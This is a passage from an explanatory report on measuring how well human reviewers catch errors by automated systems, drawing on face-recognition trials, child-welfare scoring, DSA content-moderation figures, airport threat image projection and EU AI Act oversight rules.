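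Seeing the score last may make people less likely to follow a wrong one. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers read the family's history and the new report and discussed them before looking at a similar score, if they had access to it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 cases, some of which went to teams with access to the score, and found only two cases in which a score changed the decision.

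When a score conflicted with their own judgment, the caseworkers usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to old problems. The researchers never saw them question a score that matched their judgment. People who work this way will rarely follow a wrong score, but they also won't gain much from a correct one.

### Alerts about passers-by

Hotline staff judge a case even if its score is too low. Police officers using live face recognition see only the system's alerts. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. If the system reports a match, officers in a control room compare the two pictures and decide whether colleagues should stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe six trials that researchers observed in 2018 and 2019, with 42 alerts that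 could be analysed:

| | Two trials in Stratford | Four later trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers rejected the alert | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 alerts and stopped 22 people, of whom 14 (64%) were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, and we leave out the four people lost in the crowd, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts (53%) before stopping anyone. On the same basis, they caught none in Stratford and 64% in the later trials. Fussey and Murray report that officers grew more confident in their own judgement over time. At an early briefing, one officer had described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

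Some of the rejected alerts may have been correct, since officers didn't check those people's identities. In two of the eight correct matches, officers in the control room had rejected the match or were about to, but a colleague had already stopped the person.

Officers had little time because the person was walking away. They sometimes radioed a description to colleagues while still comparing the pictures, and each time someone tried to stop the person. In the last trial, officers on the street also received alerts on handheld devices. These street officers made the decision themselves in at least five cases and were right in two. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene".

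A stricter threshold might have helped more than a more careful look. The system reported a match when its similarity score reached 0.55. In the four later trials, all nine wrong stops came from scores of 0.60 or lower, while six of the eight correct matches scored at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two correct matches. It fits the data so well partly because it was chosen afterwards, and it would probably separate wrong matches from correct ones less cleanly in another 37 alerts.

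After stopping someone, officers asked for an identity document or used a fingerprint scanner. These checks don't depend on how alike two faces look, and they exposed the 14 wrong matches. Officers arrested one of these 14 people, but only because the check showed that the person was wanted for something else. The catch rate for known false alerts is 53% if we count errors caught before a stop, and 100% if we count errors caught before an arrest. The people stopped by mistake would reasonably prefer the first measure.

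### What the latest police figures leave out

False alerts are now much rarer. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's system scanned more than three million faces in a year and gave 12 false alerts, about one for every 250,000 faces. The force has made more than 2,100 arrests using the technology.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts in the same period, eight of them about Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

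Officers therefore caught at most 40% of these false alerts before a stop, compared with about 53% in the trials. This difference doesn't show that officers had become worse at the job, because ten cases are very few and the remaining false alerts may involve closer lookalikes, which people also found harder to reject in the controlled face-matching experiments. Whatever the catch rate, six mistaken stops in a year are few compared with 962 arrests.

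The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. Suppose the system gave 1,000 correct alerts. If it recognised 90% of the wanted people who passed, it missed about 111, and if it recognised 70%, it missed about 429. The numbers of arrests and false alerts could be the same in both cases.

In a pilot by the British Transport Police, cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and gave one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed everyone who did. Readers can't tell which from the published counts without also knowing who was in the crowd.

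### A wrongful arrest after a second check

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to search a database for people who look like the suspect. They have more time to check the result, but they may repeat the system's mistake when they do. In 2023, after a face recognition match, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking, and held her for 11 hours. The authorities cleared her a month later. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that police leaders defended the software and blamed how officers had handled the photo line-up that followed the match.

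In a photo line-up, a witness tries to pick out the culprit from several pictures. A face-recognition search finds people who resemble the culprit, so a witness may well choose the same innocent person the software chose. Phone records or an alibi would be a better check, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

Sometimes officers do no further checks. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that, in a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Reno, Nevada, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that a face-recognition match needed corroboration and that there had been none. The title of ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a count for the United States. We can't turn that count into a catch rate without knowing how many false matches detectives investigated and dropped.

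### Posts removed by mistake

Social media platforms often act before any person has reviewed the case. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish error rates for their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of the system's detections that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it detected:

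| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 98% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook could report 100% accuracy, after rounding, even though its systems missed almost half of the rule-breaking items. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would find 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would still classify about 99.95% of all posts correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless.

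A single figure for a platform would be misleading, as the difference between YouTube's two rows shows, though 0.15% is so low that YouTube may be counting something unusual. All these figures come from the companies themselves and depend on what they cover. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that about 10% of removals on Facebook and Instagram were mistakes, while the DSA figures for automated moderation imply 3–4%. Meta's figure covers removals worldwide, which may explain part of the gap.

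Outsiders also can't reliably tell which errors a person had a chance to catch. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their DSA reports, but label none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. Snapchat's entries in the database include about 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content, but its own report gives 2,961.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions from the previous six months. If that rate still held, automated systems removed about 2.3 million uploads by mistake, and a reviewer would have seen most of these only if the user complained.

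Users can complain to the platform, and the DSA doesn't allow it to decide complaints by automated means alone. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the results for the second half of 2025. The largest platforms and marketplaces reversed, fully or partly, 39.1% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed an outcome:

| Service | Complaints that led to a reversal |
|---|---|
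| YouTube | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 93.5% |

Shopping services reversed far more of the contested decisions than YouTube or Snapchat. A seller may be able to settle a dispute about a product with a document, while a dispute about a post often depends on what the post means. But the types of complaint and the ways of counting them also differ, so the table doesn't show which systems are better.

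A reversal rate is a poor estimate of the error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest. Nearly half of the complaints to TikTok succeeded, leading it to reverse about 7.1 million decisions. That is equivalent to less than 3% of the roughly 259 million moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative in the same period, though the two totals don't match perfectly because some complaints concern earlier decisions. The true error rate could be higher, because some people whose posts were wrongly removed never complain.

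Some wrongful decisions survive a platform's internal review. Maynard found that independent dispute bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. Users with strong cases are probably more willing to take them to these bodies, so the figure can't be read as the share of all complaints that platforms mishandle.

### Harmful posts left up

When a platform removes a post, its author usually finds out and has a reason to object. If a harmful post stays up, its author has nothing to complain about, other people may agree with it or ignore it, and the person it harms may never see it. An appeal reveals this kind of error only if someone sees the post, reports it, learns that the platform won't act, and then objects again.

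The DSA does allow such appeals. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, accepts cases about content left up as well as content removed. But few people may make them. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, covers appeals by people who had reported content to the company. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a decision on an earlier report. The nine valid appeals can't show how many harmful posts the company left up.

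Appeal figures can improve when moderation gets worse. If a platform set its software to remove only the most obvious cases, it would probably make fewer wrongful removals and receive fewer appeals. More harmful posts would stay up, but the appeal figures wouldn't show this. Meta therefore separately tracks the prevalence of rule-breaking material on its services. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence was steady for most types of content but rose for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook and Instagram.

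### Evidence, time and complaints

Reviewers in these settings have very different chances of catching an error:

| | Child-welfare hotline | Live face recognition | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach a person | Scores that are too high or too low | False alerts | Mostly removals that users contest |
| Independent evidence | The call and the family's records | Identity papers and fingerprints, after a stop | The post and what the user says about it |
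| Time | About 12 minutes per case in Douglas County | Until the person walks away | Often no human review before removal, more time on appeal |
| Who can complain | The family, if staff investigate needlessly | The person stopped | The author of a removed post |

Independent evidence seems to matter more than time. The London officers who compared pictures accepted about half of the false alerts, and a document or fingerprint then exposed the mistake. Detectives investigating a past crime have much more time, but may not use it. According to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*, an investigator phoned Robert Dillon in December 2023 about an attempted child-luring case more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon denied involvement and said he had never been to the city. Deputies arrested him eight months later, and his lawsuit alleges that investigators failed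 to follow up evidence that could have ruled him out.

The hotline staff had both time and independent evidence, and their results don't separate the effects of the two. Staff may also get a second chance at a case they wrongly closed, because although the child can rarely complain, a teacher or doctor may call again. By following up these repeat calls, the county could find some of the cases its staff should have investigated the first time.

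## Testing reviewers in a working system

Repeat calls to a hotline can reveal its reviewers' mistakes, but most organisations have no similar source of evidence. To measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, organisations need to find the errors that reviewers accepted as well as those they caught. They can plant errors, have two people review the same cases, audit cases that nobody flagged, or study how often reviewers override the system.

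### Planting errors

Airports have long tested their screeners with threat image projection (TIP). Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it had added that item. If it had, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones, so TIP measures a relevant skill. But screeners found 79% of the real items and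 a higher share of the projected ones, reaching roughly 90% in the last 18 months.

One likely reason is that some projected items are too easy. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. The 79% doesn't measure how often screeners catch real smugglers either, because the airport chose what to hide and how. The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest, so a different mix of tests could have changed the average a lot.

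Planting errors also affects the reviewers being tested. The software put a fictional item in 2.9% of bags, partly to keep screeners alert. Real bombs are far rarer, so if the airport stopped planting items, its screeners might become less alert, and the measured rate would then no longer apply.

Screeners may also come to recognise the images. The airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item. A screener who took the average 345 tests every six months would see the same item several times over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from familiarity rather than skill.

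This form of TIP records only hits and misses. The airport knew how many other bags screeners had rejected, but many of those contained forbidden liquids, so the total didn't show how often screeners had wrongly rejected a bag. Some airports instead insert complete stored X-rays of bags, including harmless ones, which lets them measure both misses and false alarms.

The X-ray machines in this study had no automatic explosives detection, so the tests measured how well people search without help. To test reviewers of an automated system, an organisation has to plant errors in the system's output as well. It can leave the red frame off a bag containing a bomb, or put one on a harmless bag. A benefits office can take a settled case and recalculate the payment under the wrong rule. In each case, someone has to make sure the planted error doesn't reach a passenger or claimant.

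Silent errors are harder to plant, because testers can only use errors they have thought of. Reusing the system's past errors makes a test more realistic, but an organisation's list of them leaves out those nobody noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch.

### Having two people review the same cases

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two ways of adding a second reviewer. In sequential review, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In parallel review, neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review is better for measurement, because a second reviewer who knows the first decision may go along with it.

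Two independent reviews can give an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. Suppose Ana finds 60 errors, Ben finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Ana found 40 of Ben's 50, so her catch rate is about 80%. If her 60 errors are 80% of the total, there are about 75 errors. Together they found 70, so they both missed about five.

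This works only if the errors Ben finds are no easier for Ana than the ones he misses. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each person catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 55, and about 42 are on both lists. The method gives Ana a catch rate of 77%, but her true rate is 55%. It gives the correct rates of 90% and 20% when applied to easy and hard errors separately. In this example, the organisation has to separate easy errors from hard ones even if it only wants the overall rate.

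Having a second person review the same cases can measure any kind of error that reviewers see and sometimes recognise. It can't measure how often the system fails to flag a case it should have flagged if both reviewers see only flagged cases, and it won't reveal an error that both accept because they misunderstand the same rule. Someone also has to settle their disagreements, preferably with evidence that neither reviewer had.

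### Auditing unflagged cases

An organisation can estimate how many misses never reach a reviewer by auditing a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose an office has 100,000 unflagged claims and auditors find four errors in a sample of 2,000. The best estimate is 200 misses, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of totals reasonably compatible with the sample) from about 55 to 510. If the auditors find no errors, dividing three by the number of cases audited gives an approximate upper limit on the miss rate. In this example the limit is 0.15%, so the office could still have up to 150 misses.

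If reviewers also see the unflagged cases, an audit of the ones they cleared helps estimate their catch rate. Suppose they caught 300 of the system's misses, and you estimate from the audit that they let another 200 through. Their estimated catch rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%, but because the audit is uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%.

Auditors who look at the same screen as the reviewers will probably miss many of the same errors, which makes the reviewers' catch rate look too high. Auditors need better evidence, such as a call to a claimant's employer or, in breast screening, a record of the cancers that appear later.

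EDPS warns that a retrospective sample finds errors only after they may have done harm. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. This is a good way to find more errors with the same work, but auditors then have to weight the results, because a simple count would make errors in confident cases look much rarer than they are. If they check 10% of uncertain cases and 1% of confident ones, each error they find represents about 10 in the uncertain group and about 100 in the confident group.

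### Counting overrides

Override rates are cheap to collect because many systems already log them, but they are hard to interpret. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The other 5% could include both caught errors and wrongful overrides:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × wrongful-override rate)

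Each row of this table describes 1,000 invented assessments with an override rate of 5%:

| System's errors | Errors caught | Right outputs overridden | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewers aren't checking. If the organisation knows how often the system is wrong, the override rate also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. For example, if 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 5% of all outputs, they can't have caught more than a quarter of the errors.

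Experts can learn more by examining a sample of the overrides to see which corrected errors and which were mistaken. They can also check a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted to find errors they missed. Recording the direction of each override also helps. If reviewers suddenly start raising many of a tool's risk scores, the tool may have developed a fault like the one in Allegheny County.

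### How many errors a test needs

For a catch rate p and a margin of error d on either side, the number of errors needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 errors. If that kind of error occurs once in 1,000 cases, collecting that many takes about 246,000 cases, and someone has to establish the right answer in every case. If testers plant an error in one case in 35, as at the airport, reviewers will see 246 of them in about 8,600 cases.

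A margin of 10 points needs about 62 errors, while a margin of 2.5 points needs about 984. The formula assumes that each result is independent, which is rarely quite true. Suppose ten reviewers check 25 errors each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 250 results are then equivalent to about 250 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 74, independent results, and the margin grows from five points to nine. Showing the same few planted errors to many reviewers causes a similar problem.

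To compare individual screeners, Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, required 93 tests per screener. In the last six months it required 189, because most screeners scored so high that they were hard to tell apart. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level required 159 tests per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six.

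These numbers are for all types of item combined. Knives made up about 15% of one image library, so a screener who took 345 tests from it would get only about 50 with knives. An airport can therefore measure its whole team's catch rate for knives accurately long before it can fairly rank individual screeners by theirs.

### Measuring five kinds of error

Measuring how often reviewers catch each of five kinds of error, to within five percentage points, takes 246 errors of each kind, or 1,230 in all. With one planted error in every 35 cases, reviewers would see them all in about 43,000 cases. Without planting, the rarest kind determines how long the test takes. If errors occur once in 1,000 cases and the rarest kind makes up 2% of them, collecting 246 of that kind takes 12.3 million cases.

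A smaller test would keep the total at about 246 errors, with 49 of each kind. The catch rate for each kind would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a 90% rate from a 40% one. The organisation could still calculate a pooled rate with a margin of about five points.

Merging two kinds of error is reasonable if reviewers need the same evidence and knowledge to catch both, the harm is similar, and the measured catch rates are close. In the emissions experiment, the catch rates for misspelt numbers and for numbers from the wrong year or scope were about five percentage points apart. If the mix of those two kinds changed by 50 points, their pooled catch rate would move by less than three points. Misapplied definitions should stay separate because people caught them far less often.

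The lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough to justify merging two kinds of error. If their true catch rates were 85% and 70%, a test with 49 errors of each kind would fail to show a significant difference more often than not.

### Reporting the results

Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and its software flags 3,000 as suspicious, 1,000 of them correctly. Reviewers check every flag. They also check the payment amounts for a random half of all claims and look for undeclared income in a random 5% of unflagged claims. To measure catch rates, testers plant 100 misses and 250 errors of each of the first three kinds in the table. Audits provide the estimated number of real errors.

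| Kind of error | Errors a year | Share shown to reviewers | Catch rate when shown (95% interval) | Cost of each uncaught error | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 2,000 | 100% | 90% (86–93%) | €50 | 5% of correct flags |
| Misread figure | 600 | 50% | 80% (75–84%) | €200 | 1% of right amounts |
| Wrong rule applied | 300 | 50% | 32% (27–38%) | €1,500 | 1% of right amounts |
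| Miss (undeclared income) | 400 | 5% | 40% (31–50%) | €2,000 | 1% of correctly unflagged claims |
| Silent software fault | Unknown | Unknown | Not measured | Unknown | Not measured |

At these rates, reviewers catch 2,096 of the 2,470 known errors they see, a pooled catch rate of 85%. But they prevent only 15% of the cost of all known errors, because most of the errors they catch are false alarms that cost little.

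The separate rows also help the office decide what training to give reviewers. Training in the benefit rules could prevent many more wrong payments, but training in how to spot undeclared income would achieve little because reviewers see only 20 of the 400 misses.

Reviewers check about 50,000 correct amounts, so even at a wrongful-override rate of 1% they would wrongly change about 500 of them, while correcting only 288 wrong ones. The office would want to know what those 500 changes cost before asking reviewers to check more payments.

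The confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the test. They don't allow for planted errors being easier to catch than real ones, so the office should state how it measured each rate. It should also keep the nearly empty row for silent faults, so that nobody assumes there are no such faults.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, two competent people must separately confirm the match, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Records of their disagreements could help measure the catch rate for false matches, but not for people the system failed to recognise. The article doesn't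 require anyone to measure catch rates, overall or by kind of error.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The law presumes that a system complies if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, only one such standard, on quality management, existed in October 2026. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which Germany's standards body published for comment in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026). Its table of contents includes retrospective review, testing for automation bias, and the independence of people who check biometric matches.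 No heading mentions catch rates or results by kind of error, though the text beneath them could still require either. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers practical recommendations.

In its 2025 paper, which is advice and not law, the EDPS calls for standard measures of whether reviewers detect and correct errors, but it doesn't ask organisations to report results separately for false positives and false negatives. It also suggests telling reviewers to watch especially for whichever of the two does more harm. In the letter-search experiments, warning people about one kind of error didn't help them catch more of it, so an organisation that follows this suggestion should test whether it works.

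A follow-up checklist from EDPS (2026) helps EU institutions assess their own oversight and calls for more formal, fail-safe processes where the risks are high. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the checklist to other organisations too.

### The case for a single figure

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with practical tests of reviewers. Checklists need few resources, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Tests give evidence of whether oversight works, but they need time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, small businesses won't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass.

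A single catch rate with a pass mark would partly solve this. Estimating one rate takes fewer errors than estimating five, managers and the public can understand it, and a regulator can use it to compare organisations. Aviation already partly works this way, since EU rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP score falls below a threshold.

Measuring only an overall detection rate reduces the work less than it appears to, because a much larger test is needed only to get precise rates for every kind of error. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes software that already breaks down screeners' results by type of threat.

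Some people need more detail from a test of reviewers than others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which leads to changes in the system or its use, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A compliance officer may be satisfied with one figure, but someone deciding whether to retrain the system or change the review process needs to know which errors get through.

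Comparability is the weakest of the three arguments. Suppose two offices have these results:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms caught | 90% | 92% |
| Misses caught | 50% | 60% |
| False alarms as a share of errors shown | 90% | 50% |
| Pooled catch rate | 86% | 76% |
| Pooled rate if 70% were false alarms | 78% | 82% |

Office B is better at catching both kinds of error, but its pooled rate is ten points lower because it sees more misses. Statisticians correct for the same problem when they compare death rates in towns with older and younger populations, by applying each town's rates to a common age mix. The last row likewise applies each office's catch rates to a common mix of errors. The adjustment is approximate because catch rates can change with the mix, as they did in the letter-search experiments.

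A regulator could avoid much of this problem by giving similar organisations, such as hospitals that read the same kind of mammogram, the same set of planted errors and correct outputs, and setting a pass mark for both catches and wrongful overrides. But if the pass mark used a single catch rate for missed cancers and false alarms combined, a hospital could make up for missing more cancers by dismissing more false alarms, so the regulator would need a separate minimum catch rate for cancers.
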